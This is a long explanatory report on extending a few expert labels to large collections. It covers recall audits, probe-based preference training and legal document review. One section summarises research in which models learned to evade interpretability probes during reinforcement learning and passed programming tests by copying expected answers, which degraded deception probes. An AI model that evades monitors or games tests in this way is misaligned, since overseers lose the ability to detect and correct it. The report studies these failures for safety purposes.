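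Cross-prediction requires all 500 labels to be a random sample, so it can't use a seed set chosen by an ordinary active learning rule. If 2% of answers are dangerous, each probe would train on only about nine dangerous answers. The method therefore suits common properties, such as missing warnings, better than rare ones.

### What is left in the excluded pool?

Suppose propagation selects 10,000 of 100,000 answers for the specialist and excludes the other 90,000. The specialist reads all 10,000 and finds 1,000 dangerous ones. This review does not measure how many dangerous answers are among the 90,000.

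*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels from the selected set cannot limit the number of misses at all without assumptions about how the selected and excluded sets are related. If every excluded answer were dangerous, the specialist would still have seen the same labels on the 10,000 selected answers. A method that uses only those labels gives the same result in that case as in the actual one, so to be valid in both it must allow for 90,000 misses. Without such assumptions, high precision among the selected answers is therefore not evidence of high recall.

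The specialist has to read a random sample of the excluded answers, which lawyers call an elusion sample. Suppose she reads 300 and all are harmless. By the same calculation as for a cluster, up to about 1% of the pool, or about 900 of the 90,000 answers, could still be dangerous at 95% confidence. Recall could then be as low as 1,000/1,900, or 53%.

The same audit gives a much better lower bound on recall if the selected set contains more positives, because recall depends on the number of positives found as well as the number missed. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. An audit finds no relevant sentences among 300 excluded ones and 100 among 500 selected ones. With 95% confidence that both bounds hold, the selected set has at least 4,983 relevant sentences and the excluded pool has at most 853, so recall is at least 85%.

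Better recall guarantees quickly become expensive. To show with error probability δ that fewer than m positives remain among N₀ excluded cases, a random audit that finds none needs about

N₀ · (1 − δ^(1/m)) ≤ (N₀/m) · ln(1/δ)

labels. At 95% confidence, that is roughly 3N₀/m. For the hospital's 90,000 excluded answers and 1,000 known positives, the numbers are as follows.

| Recall to guarantee | Misses allowed | Excluded answers to read, all harmless |
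|---|---|---|
| 53% | about 900 | 300 |
| 80% | 250 | 1,070 |
| 90% | 111 | 2,380 |
| 95% | 52 | 4,950 |
| 99% | 10 | 21,500 |

No cleverer audit can avoid this growth. Suppose the pool has no positives, and a method reads T of its answers and certifies that there are fewer than m. Now hide m positives at random in the pool. The chance that the method comes across any of them is at most mT/N₀, and if it doesn't, it will wrongly issue the same certificate. For a method that wrongly certifies with probability at most δ, and fails to certify an empty pool with probability at most β, the average number of labels must be at least

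(1 − β − δ) · N₀/m.

With both probabilities at 5%, guaranteeing 90% recall takes at least 720 labels on average, compared with 2,380 for the simple audit. The bound applies even if the method chooses each case based on earlier labels and the labels it reads in the selected set are not counted. It covers only guarantees that make no assumptions about where the misses are. Correct assumptions can reduce the number of labels needed, but the audit then no longer checks those assumptions.

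The table also assumes that the specialist finds no misses. If 50 dangerous answers remain in the pool, true recall is 95%, but an audit of 2,380 answers has only about a one-in-four chance of finding none of them. In the sentence example, finding one relevant sentence among the 300 raises the upper limit on misses from 853 to 1,287, and finding two raises it to 1,668. The hospital should therefore plan a larger audit than the table suggests, to give a good but imperfect system a fair chance of passing.

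Dividing the pool by score and reading more answers near the cutoff can find more misses, but it does not always give a better guarantee for the same number of labels. A simple method sets a separate limit for each part and adds the limits up. If reviewers read 150 answers in each of two equal halves and find them all harmless, the total is about 2,190 possible misses, more than twice the limit from a single sample of 300. Dividing the pool helps if one part has nearly all the misses and the others are small or almost certainly clean.

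### Running the audit

The audit labels have to stay separate from everything that shapes the propagation. If the specialist finds 20 false positives and someone adjusts the cutoff to remove them, the same 200 labels will make the new version look better than it is. The labels can then join the seed set, but the new version needs a new audit. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that one can avoid this problem when testing several cutoffs by fixing the cutoffs and the target in advance, starting with the cutoff that selects the most cases, and moving to stricter ones until the first failure. The last cutoff that passed has the full 95% guarantee, with no correction needed for having tested the others.

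Expert labels must also remain distinguishable from model-supplied labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of 54 code-quality test cases, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. For most of the suite, the reported agreement is therefore agreement with another model, a weakness the paper acknowledges. Model-supplied labels can be used as f in the formulas above, but not as Y.

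The specialist should label each audit case without seeing its propagated label or score, since a plausible suggestion is easy to accept. If seeing the labels made the specialist overlook half of the 28 errors in the example, agreement would rise from 86% to 93%, and the corrected rate from 24% to 27%, even though the propagated labels hadn't changed. A specialist auditing an excluded pool also knows that the system classified every case as harmless. Mixing in some selected cases would hide how each case was classified.

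An average error rate can also hide a group for which propagation works badly. Suppose 20 of the 200 audited answers are about children, and 8 of the 28 errors are among them. The error rate is then 40% for children and 11% for everyone else. But with only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the children's rate runs from about 19% to 64%. Measuring an error rate near 14% to within 5 percentage points takes about 185 labels in each group, so the hospital has to decide before the audit which groups matter most and draw extra cases from them. The overall estimate then has to weight each group by its share of the collection.

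Every method in this section corrects towards what the expert would say, which may differ from the truth. If 2% of answers are dangerous and the specialist wrongly marks 3% of the harmless ones, even a complete review would give a rate of 4.9%. If the specialist recognises only 80% of dangerous answers, the limit of about 900 misses in the excluded pool must be divided by 0.8, giving about 1,120.

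How often experts agree with each other helps show how large these errors are. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues (2023) found GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators over 80% of the time, about as often as two human evaluators agreed with each other. Without the human comparison, GPT-4 would appear to fail nearly 20% of the time.

Suppose two specialists label the 200 audit cases independently and agree on 88% of them. If each case has a correct answer and the specialists make random errors at the same rate, each is wrong about 6.4% of the time, because 2 × 0.064 × 0.936 ≈ 0.12. Even perfect propagation would then agree with each specialist only 93.6% of the time, and the observed 86% agreement would correspond to a propagation error rate of about 9%, not 14%. The calculation fails if propagation has learned one specialist's habits from the seed set, because it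 will then repeat that specialist's mistakes and agree with them too often. A specialist who did not label the seed set is therefore a better auditor.

A different panel might still give a different result. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with experts on executive decisions, notes that its numbers would change with another group of evaluators, and that the study becomes harder to repeat as the original experts become unavailable. The hospital should therefore keep each specialist's labels separately and publish the agreement between specialists next to the error rate. For a rare danger, it should also report how many of the answers marked dangerous by one specialist were also marked dangerous by the other, because two specialists can agree on 96% of all answers by chance.

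## Can propagated labels train a model?

An audit can correct an estimated rate later, but it can't undo what a model has already learned from wrong labels. In one direct test, a probe used 500 labels to produce 50,000. Training on them helped most of the models about as much as 1,000 to 2,500 ordinary labels would have, which is a useful gain but far short of 50,000.

### From 500 preferences to 50,000

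The test concerned preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same request. A label marks one answer in each pair as better, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer and less likely to give the other. The hospital could use this to bring its chatbot closer to the specialist's judgment, but training sets often contain tens of thousands of pairs.

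In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used a probe to label most of their answer pairs. They ran a model on 500 labelled pairs and recorded activations at the last token of each answer, from three layers near the middle of the network. They then trained a logistic probe on these activations to tell better answers from worse ones. The probe scored both answers in each of up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs, and they labelled the higher-scoring answer "better". Finally, they applied ordinary preference optimisation. The models had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters.

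The labels came from three existing collections. In HH-RLHF, people chose between two chatbot replies, while in Nectar and UltraFeedback, GPT-4 ranked or scored replies. The table shows how often different labellers agreed with these original labels, where random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

| Labeller | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with 500 labels (three models) | 58–62% | 75–79% | 60–63% |
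| Classifier fine-tuned on the same 500 labels (Qwen 3 0.6B) | 56.5% | 85.5% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, asked directly | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B, asked directly | 51.2% | 85.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B, asked directly | 47.2% | 89.9% | 71.2% |

On Nectar and UltraFeedback, the largest model outperformed all the probes without using any labels. This is unsurprising, since one language model was predicting another's choices. On HH-RLHF, where people made the choices, asking a model directly was no better than guessing, but the probe did somewhat better. The HH-RLHF result is more relevant to a specialist whose judgment a general-purpose model may not share.

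Annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, so Galatolo and Beloucif consider 58–62% close to the ceiling. But as with the two specialists who label the same audit cases, a predictor can match an annotator more often than annotators match each other. If annotators split in the same proportion on every pair of responses, always predicting the majority's choice would match a single annotator 75.5% of the time. The ceiling is as low as 63% only if annotators all agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest.

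On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the probe's mistakes were concentrated in pairs whose two responses were similar in length. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that these are the most subjective pairs, but the probe may also have been relying on length. Discarding labels with less confident scores improved label accuracy only marginally.

### How many ordinary labels is that worth?

Galatolo and Beloucif compared the trained models by having another language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, choose the better of two answers to each of 500 requests. In the first comparison, both versions of each model relied on the same 500 labels. One version trained on them directly, and the other trained on the 50,000 labels the probe produced from them. The version trained on the probe's labels won for four of the five models.

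Only two of those wins are clear. With 500 requests, chance alone typically produces a gap of 17 to 19 between wins and losses. The gap was 92 for Qwen 3 14B and 55 for Llama 3.2 3B, but only 17 for Llama 3.2 1B and 2 for Gemma 3 4B.

Galatolo and Beloucif then gave the direct method more labels but kept the probe at 500. They trained on HH-RLHF with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the most common method. The table shows the probe-labelled model's wins minus its losses, as a percentage of all requests.

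| Model | 500 original labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | +18 | +6 | −21 | −21 | −34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | −6 | −26 | −39 | −43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11 | +6 | −18 | −36 | −27 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3 | +6 | −13 | −32 | −37 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | −3 | +2 | −32 | −47 | −46 |

For four models, the crossover lies between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels. Gemma was already behind at 1,000, although counting ties in its favour hides this.

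A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If each label is +1 or −1 and a propagated label matches the original with probability q, the propagated label carries on average only 2q − 1 of the original signal, while its random variation stays about the same size. Matching the precision of one original label therefore takes about 1/(2q − 1)² propagated ones. With q = 0.6 it takes 25, so 50,000 propagated labels are about as informative as 2,000 original ones. The close match may be partly luck, because the formula assumes that errors are independent, and a probe's errors are not.

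By the same formula, the labels' value depends heavily on their accuracy, q. At q = 0.55, the 50,000 labels would be worth only 500, no more than the specialist started with. At q = 0.75, they would be worth 12,500. The hospital can measure q on held-out expert labels before it trains a model.

### Which training methods tolerate wrong labels?

Training methods differ in how hard they push on each label. Let m measure how much training has favoured the chosen answer y⁺ over the rejected answer y⁻:

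m = [log π(y⁺) − log π₀(y⁺)] − [log π(y⁻) − log π₀(y⁻)]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability before training. DPO minimises −log σ(βm), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and β is a constant. This loss keeps falling as m grows, so a model that can learn each pair separately will keep increasing m even when the label is wrong. Another method, IPO, minimises (m − 1/(2β))², which is smallest when m equals 1/(2β). With β = 0.1, the value Galatolo and Beloucif used, this target is 5.

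Label smoothing also gives DPO a target. It treats each label as wrong with probability ε, so the loss is smallest at βm = log((1 − ε)/ε). This value is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 0.4 for ε = 0.4. On HH-RLHF the probe is wrong about 40% of the time, so heavy smoothing should suit its labels.

In a test with Qwen 3 0.6B, raising ε from 0 to 0.4 reduced how often the probe-labelled model lost to the model trained on 50,000 original labels, from 63% to 33%. Most of the difference became ties, which rose from 20% to 43%, and it still lost more often than it won.

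With ties excluded, Galatolo and Beloucif's results don't support their conclusion that IPO tolerates noisy labels best. The table shows the number of runs, across five models and three collections, in which the probe-labelled model won more often than it lost. KTO trains on single answers marked good or bad, and CPO omits the comparison with the starting model.

| Method | Beat random labels | Beat 50,000 original labels |
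|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| KTO | 15 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| CPO | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| IPO | 3 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

Models trained with IPO on probe labels lost to those trained on random labels in all ten runs on Nectar and UltraFeedback. Labels that carry real information should not do worse than random ones unless the training itself is harmful. Random labels tend to cancel out and leave the model near where it started, while consistent labels move it further, which under IPO seems to have made the answers worse. The probe labels' eight wins over the original labels under IPO may therefore be due to bad runs on the original labels rather than good probe labels.

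Random labels are an unreliable baseline for other methods too. With KTO on HH-RLHF, Gemma trained on probe labels beat Gemma trained on random labels by 74% to 2%, but it beat the starting model by only 44% to 41%, so the random labels had evidently damaged the model.

With DPO, Qwen 3 14B trained on probe labels beat its starting model by 71% to 19%, but beat the version trained on random labels by only 48% to 43%. Much of the improvement may have come from training on the collection's answers, regardless of which answer the labels favoured. A fair test of propagation compares the model trained on propagated labels with the starting model, a model trained on random labels and a model trained directly on the same expert labels.

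Nearly all of these scores come from a language model, although the method is meant for people whose preferences language models judge badly. Four annotators checked 250 pairs of answers, or about 40 for each comparison. They agreed that a model trained with DPO on probe labels loses to one trained on 50,000 original labels. For Llama 3.2 3B trained with IPO, however, they preferred the probe-labelled model to the original-label one by 76% to 19%, whereas the automatic judge preferred the original-label one by 45% to 34%. The sample is too small to settle which is right, but the disagreement weakens the case for relying on the automatic judge.

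### Preferences that alignment training may hide

Galatolo and Beloucif also examined PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries. In a pretrained Llama 3.2 1B, the average activations of preferred and rejected answers were clearly separated. In the version Meta had trained further to follow instructions and mainstream preferences, most of that separation was gone. They conclude that alignment training erases the signal for less common preferences.

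If that is right, a specialist with unusual standards should fit the probe on the pretrained model. But the evidence is a plot of distances between averages, which are a poor guide to probe accuracy. On the standard collections, alignment training increased the distance by up to 40%, while probe accuracy usually changed by less than three percentage points. Fitting one probe on each version of the model and comparing them on held-out expert labels would be a more direct test and take little effort.

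A further experiment trained a probe on 500 labels from Africans aged 18 to 24, then used it to label all of PRISM's roughly 27,000 pairs. In six of eight runs, a model trained on the probe's labels wrote answers more similar to the group's preferred ones than a model trained on all of the group's labels did. (The paper counts seven, but its table shows two losses, one for each model trained with DPO.) Similarity was measured by the distance between embeddings, which probably reflects style more than quality, and nobody from the group judged the answers.

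### Using a probe as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training, whereas in preference optimisation the answers exist before the probe scores them. The model gets a reward for each new answer and shifts towards whatever scores well, including answers the probe overrates. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, took this risk in *Features as Rewards* (2026) to reduce hallucinations (false statements) in Gemma 3 12B's long factual answers.

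Their system has four probes. One finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe's score reaches 0.7, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct the claim. The other two probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores provide the reward.

A clear, specific correction that the probe scores at 0.8 earns a reward of 0.8. A retraction with the same score earns at most 0.52, since retracting is easier than correcting. A further penalty grows for as long as retractions make up more than 40% of responses. Vague responses earn 0, and illegible ones earn −0.2.

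The labels for all four probes came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, not from human experts. Gemini extracted nearly five million claims from Gemma's answers and checked them with web searches. It also graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. A specialist who spent one minute on each correction or retraction would need about 11,000 hours for those grades alone. The study therefore shows how to extend an expensive automatic grader. It remains an open question whether a few hundred expert labels could replace that grader.

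The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations. Before training, Gemma made about 17.5 false claims per answer. The reduction has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | False claims left per answer | Share of the original total |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model writes fewer false claims unaided | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Corrections inserted in the text improve what follows | 9.6 | 35 points |
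| Corrections and retractions resolve individual claims | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first part remains if the probes are switched off. The untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections already achieved a reduction of about 31%. According to Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, 24.9 points of that came from the insertions' effect on later text. The full 58% also requires the model to write 32 versions of each correction so that a probe can help pick one.

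The probes added something beyond their labels. When Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma directly on the graded corrections and retractions, the reduction was 39%, and without help the model made as many false claims as before. They ran this comparison only once. Prompting Gemma to judge its own corrections in words also worked poorly. With 256 versions to choose from, the probes picked corrections that resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the flagged claims than Gemma's picks did.

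Scoring with the probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps. Web searches by Gemini would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. The $3,800 excludes the labels that trained the probes. Those labels would have cost roughly $60,000, assuming the same price per search and one paid search for each batch of ten claims and for each graded response. With the labels included, web search would have cost closer to five times as much as the probes for a single training run, although later runs can reuse the probes.

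Gemini also measured the final result, so any systematic mistakes it makes could affect both the probes and the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues checked over 500 random examples by hand but gave no error rate. With independent expert labels, a sample of that size could have served as an audit and provided a margin of error for the 58%.

They also checked for side effects. The trained model made as many factual claims per answer as before, so it had not just become vaguer. In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, except for a two-point drop on MMLU. In about 3% of answers with inserted corrections, a mistaken retraction disrupted the rest of the text. In one, the model wrote that it did not know the court case it was discussing and then kept interrupting its own answer.

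Before training, Gemma kept a true claim 29–43% of the time when the monitor wrongly flagged it. After training it practically never did, because the reward scheme gave no reward for keeping a claim. This change is more worrying for medical use, where the claim could be a correct dose. It affects about one true claim per answer, and the 58% figure already counts these as new errors.

### What does training do to the probe?

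A model can avoid a probe by writing different text or by representing the same text differently. If s is the probe's score and π(τ) is the probability of writing text τ, the gradient of the average score has two terms:

E[s · ∇ log π(τ)] + E[∇s]

The first term changes which texts the model writes, and the second changes a given text's score by altering the activations used to compute it. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term because it treats the reward as a fixed number, though the activations can still shift as a side effect.

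Suppose dangerous answers have activations near (2, 1), harmless ones are near (0, 1), and the probe reads the first coordinate. If training moves the dangerous answers to (0, 3), the old probe no longer detects them, but a new probe would find them using the second coordinate. If half of them move to (0, 3) and half to (0, −1), their average matches that of the harmless answers, so no linear probe separates the two groups well, though a nonlinear one still could. If all the dangerous answers move to (0, 1), that layer no longer contains the information needed to tell them apart from harmless ones.

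*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, reports these kinds of changes in models with up to 32 billion parameters. The original probe lost accuracy when training included the second term but stayed largely reliable otherwise. Refitting a linear probe recovered the concept in most settings.

Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it read the trained model's text, so changes in the trained model's own activations could not affect the reward. As a check, they later used the probes to choose among 32 corrections, and the success rate was almost the same with the frozen model's activations as with the trained model's. When Fel and colleagues trained a model to be less harmful, they similarly found that a fixed direction on a frozen copy worked better than probes they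 kept updating.

A model can still find text that fools the probe when the probe runs on a frozen copy. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of this research, describes an experiment by Gupta and Jenner that rewarded a model for harmful answers that evaded a probe. About 30% of the evasion remained when the original and trained models were given identical text, so that share came from changed activations. The rest presumably came from changed text, which a frozen copy would not have blocked.

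In Prasad and colleagues' study, the best evidence against this kind of evasion is that Gemini's grades improved along with the reward. The share of correctly flagged claims that the model fixed or properly retracted rose from 17% to 52%. However, Gemini had trained the probes, so text that fools both would still count as a success. The review suggests that evasion was unlikely here because the honest strategy of stating known facts and admitting gaps in knowledge was easy to learn. Evasion may be more likely in tasks without an easy honest strategy.

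Probes can also fail when training doesn't use them. The review cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which models learned to pass programming tests by copying the expected answer into the code. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, even though training included no penalty based on a probe. A new probe trained on this behaviour scored 1.00. The hospital should therefore recheck its probes after any further training of the chatbot.

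Researchers disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* argues that optimisation pressure eventually ruins any tool for reading a model's internals. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* replies that adding a probe's score to the reward differs from sending gradients through the probe, and that using internals in training could help safety. Experimental results are mixed too. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), probe penalties gave limited protection and models learned to evade the probe. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports that choosing robot actions by sparse autoencoder features raised the internal reward without making the robot more successful. Goodfire has reproduced its hallucination result on its own training platform, which is not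 an independent replication.

The review's main advice is to keep some measures out of training, choosing ones unlikely to fail in the same way as the probe. For the hospital, the obvious choice is a fresh audit sample of the trained chatbot's answers.

### Steering with 50 examples

With so few labels, the hospital might prefer not to retrain the model at all. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs, and removing the vector restores the original model. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, built such vectors from 50 examples with written feedback. They ran the model on each example with and without the feedback in the prompt, and rewrote both sets of activations as sparse autoencoder features. The steering vector is the average difference:

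v = (1/50) Σᵢ [features(example i with feedback) − features(example i alone)]

On one task, the feedback was lawyers' comments on whether a text was misinformation with legal consequences. Steering raised F1 on the positive class from 16.1 to 16.9 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 12.6 to 17.8 for Gemma 2 9B. On legal definitions of hate speech, steering raised Llama's F1 from 15.3 to 30.4 but lowered Gemma's from 36.8 to 21.4. Putting three solved examples in the prompt worked better than steering on that task for both models.

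Luo and colleagues conclude that steering did not improve the models' understanding of the tasks, and report that it produced more nonsensical output. Steering may make a chatbot more cautious in general, but these results give little reason to expect that it would teach the chatbot which doses a specialist considers dangerous.

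## What has legal document review shown?

For more than a decade, lawyers have extended their judgments about some documents to large collections, mostly to find documents rather than to train models. During discovery in an American lawsuit, each side can request documents from the other. The side that receives a request must hand over the documents the request covers, called responsive documents, and may have to search millions of emails and files for them. Reading everything is usually too expensive, so lawyers label some documents as responsive or not, and a model trained on those labels ranks the rest. This is called technology-assisted review, or TAR. In 2012, Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge in New York, wrote the first judicial opinion approving TAR, according to *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026).

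Junior lawyers hired for the job often supply the labels that train the model, while an expert on the case may label only a small sample to check the result. Legal review therefore shows how far a model can extend junior lawyers' labels when an expert audits the result.

### Reviewing in ranked order

The usual method is continuous active learning (CAL), which the consultant Douglas Forrest describes in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an ACEDS article for e-discovery specialists. The software scores every document, and reviewers read the highest-scoring ones first, which is the relevance-first rule for choosing cases. Each decision updates the model, which then rescores the remaining documents. The review stops when new batches contain few responsive documents.

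By then the collection has split into three groups: documents the reviewers marked responsive, documents they read and rejected, and documents nobody read. The unread documents are the excluded pool, which lawyers call the null set or the discard pile.

Choosing when to stop reviewing is difficult. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) point out that most stopping rules for this kind of review lack valid statistical guarantees, and they propose sampling rules that have them. They also found that exceeding the recall target, which counted as harmless or even desirable in earlier evaluations, is a major source of unnecessary cost.

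Under CAL, people still read every responsive document that the process finds, so the work grows with their number. S-CAL, a scalable version developed by Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman, sets the number of labels in advance. It works down the ranking in steadily larger batches, and reviewers label only a random sample of each large batch. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for the documents they skip.

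The model trained on these labels then classifies the whole collection. S-CAL also uses the weights to estimate its own recall and precision at every cutoff. Those estimates take the reviewers' labels as correct, so they can't reveal mistakes the reviewers make consistently.

### Generative AI against a review team

In June 2026 the American law firm Redgrave compared CAL with a newer approach, in which a lawyer writes instructions and a generative AI model labels every document. The study, which Keeling summarises in *Results Are In*, used about 45,000 documents from a public archive of opioid-industry records. To be responsive, a document had to contain evidence of compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for federal requirements; mentioning opioids or sales was not enough.

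Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes a review that the company ran. A 24-person team, unaware that it was part of a study, read documents in the order that Relativity Active Learning ranked them. A generative tool, Relativity aiR for Review, labelled the same collection. An expert then judged 1,000 random documents without seeing either result and found 73 responsive.

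*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) gives the results with 95% confidence intervals. The counts below are calculated from its percentages.

| Workflow | Marked responsive in the sample | Expert agreed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 224 | 64 | 87.7% (78–94%) | 28.6% (23–35%) |
| Active learning with reviewers | 120 | 47 | 64.4% (52–75%) | 39.2% (30–48%) |

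The two recall intervals do not overlap, so chance in sampling is unlikely to explain the gap. The AI workflow also took about 18 hours of attorney time, compared with 1,123 hours for the review team. However, its precision was low. For each document it marked responsive that the expert agreed was responsive, it marked about 2.5 that the expert did not.

Precision evidently depends on the collection. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, reports 89% recall and 85% precision in an earlier test of the same tool on 1,600 documents from a real case. Keeling attributes the low precision in the opioid study partly to how few of the documents were responsive. Cormack and Grossman doubt this explanation, because older systems in a 2009 public evaluation reached 67–88% precision on email collections where only 0.3–1.5% of messages were responsive.

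### Who has the last word?

Cormack and Grossman wrote their paper as a reply to the Redgrave study. They argue that 87.7% and 64.4% are answers to different tasks. In the older workflow, a document counted as found only if the ranking surfaced it and a junior reviewer then marked it responsive. The AI's labels were final, with no reviewer to reject them. When both workflows have the same last step, active learning has the higher recall:

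| Who makes the final decision | Generative AI | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Junior reviewers | 59.5% | 64.4% |
| The tool | 87.7% | 97.2% |

Adding the reviewers lowers the AI's recall because they reject many documents that the expert would keep.

The second row of this table makes active learning look better than it was, though. The reviewers had examined 34,409 documents chosen by the ranking, or 76% of the collection, before they stopped. Without their decisions, the company would have to hand over all of those documents, and only about 9% would be responsive by the expert's standard. Cormack and Grossman say that most people would consider such a review disproportionate.

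S-CAL gives them a better argument. They trained it on 2,000 of the junior reviewers' labels, leaving out the 1,000 documents that the expert had judged, and repeated this 20 times. S-CAL roughly matched the AI tool at both of the tool's cutoffs. The liberal cutoff, which produced the 87.7%, includes documents that the tool labeled "marginal" and some for which it returned an error. The strict cutoff includes only those labeled "responsive" or "highly responsive". S-CAL allows any cutoff, so lawyers can choose how many extra documents to accept for higher recall.

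About 2,000 ordinary labels, covering 4% of the collection, therefore worked roughly as well as a generative model with instructions written for the case. Producing them at the review team's pace would take around 50–65 hours, more than the AI's 18 hours but far less than 1,123 hours. Neither the labeling time nor the AI's 18 hours needs to grow with the collection. This matters for the full archive of 1.4 million documents, which the comparison did not cover.

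Both sides have a stake in the result. Cormack and Grossman developed S-CAL, and Keeling's summary appeared on the blog of Relativity, which sells the AI tool. Redgrave gave Cormack and Grossman its data, which made the reply possible, but has kept its AI instructions confidential, so outsiders can rerun S-CAL but not the AI workflow. The study also covers only one case, one review team and one set of instructions. The dispute was so widely publicised that the results may not carry over to an obscure one.

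### Closer to the expert than its teachers were

Cormack and Grossman also found that S-CAL agreed with the expert more than the junior reviewers who had trained it did. They measured agreement by overlap, also called the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents both parties mark responsive divided by the number at least one marks responsive.

| Compared with the expert | Overlap |
|---|---|
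| Generative AI, liberal cutoff | 0.275 |
| Junior reviewers | 0.322 |
| S-CAL | 0.361 |
| Generative AI, strict cutoff | 0.421 |

A model can be more accurate than the people who labeled its training data if some of their mistakes are random and average out in training. A hospital that could afford only junior doctors' labels would benefit in the same way, as long as the doctors didn't all share a misconception.

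The evidence for this is weak, because the expert found only 73 responsive documents. Cormack and Grossman set S-CAL's cutoff where its estimated precision and recall were equal, and at that point a system marks about as many documents as are responsive. S-CAL had learned what counts as responsive from the reviewers, so it presumably marked about as many documents as they did, which was about 120 in the sample. An overlap of 0.361 with the expert would then mean it found 51 of the expert's 73 documents, compared with the reviewers' 47.

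A difference of four documents could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of the reviewers' overlap is about 0.04, as large as the gap. Cormack and Grossman say the result agrees with their earlier research, which makes it more believable than this sample alone would.

The expert's own judgments varied by more than that difference. In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron describes how Redgrave showed the expert the AI's reasoning on 151 documents that the AI had marked responsive and the expert had not. The expert changed ten of them to responsive and six to borderline. If those ten changes were right, the expert's blind review had found at most 73 of 83 responsive documents, or 88%.

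Redgrave did not run the opposite test of showing the expert arguments against the documents already marked responsive. Rechecking disagreements in one direction could only raise the AI's score. Cameron adds that, without a second expert, nobody can tell whether the AI corrected the first expert or merely persuaded them.

Disagreement on this scale is normal in legal work. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier studies in which the overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.158 to 0.350. When one archivist judged the same documents twice, the overlap ranged from 0.602 to 0.806. If the same number of documents is marked relevant in both reviews, an overlap of J means that each review contains a share 2J/(1 + J) of the other. One professional would then have a recall of 27–52% measured against another, and the archivist would have a recall of 75–89% measured against their own earlier judgments.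 A recall of 95% against a single expert is therefore more than one should expect even from that expert's second review.

### How 100% became 64%

Lawyers usually check a CAL review with an elusion sample, a random sample of the unread documents. Suppose reviewers marked R documents as responsive and left U unread, and that a share e of the sample turns out to be responsive. The usual estimate of recall is

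R / (R + e · U).

In the Redgrave study, reviewers sampled the documents that the active-learning workflow had discarded and found no responsive ones, so e = 0 and the formula gives a recall of 100%. The expert's blind review of a random sample from the whole collection gave a recall estimate of 64%.

The elusion sample was nearly right about the discarded documents. The ranking had sent the reviewers 71 of the 73 documents the expert considered responsive, but the reviewers rejected 24 of those 71. The elusion sample could not include these 24 because someone had already read them. Training the model on the rejections as if they were correct did further harm.

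The ACEDS article shows how large the effect can be with a hypothetical case in which reviewers have read one million of five million documents and an expert then samples all three groups.

| | Marked responsive | Read and rejected | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Responsive according to the expert | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated responsive in the group | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

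The elusion formula counts all 250,000 marked documents as correct and leaves out the rejected ones, which gives 250,000/(250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. With all three samples, the estimate is 225,000 found out of 605,000 responsive documents, or 37%.

Forrest has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in several large cases, including two discussed below, and plaintiffs usually want stricter checks on the documents they receive. The numbers in the hypothetical case are also extreme, because the reviewers wrongly rejected 40% of the documents in the middle group. In the Redgrave sample, the expert would have kept only about 4% of the documents that the reviewers had read and rejected. If the hypothetical case used 4% instead of 40%, recall would be 67%, much closer to the elusion estimate.

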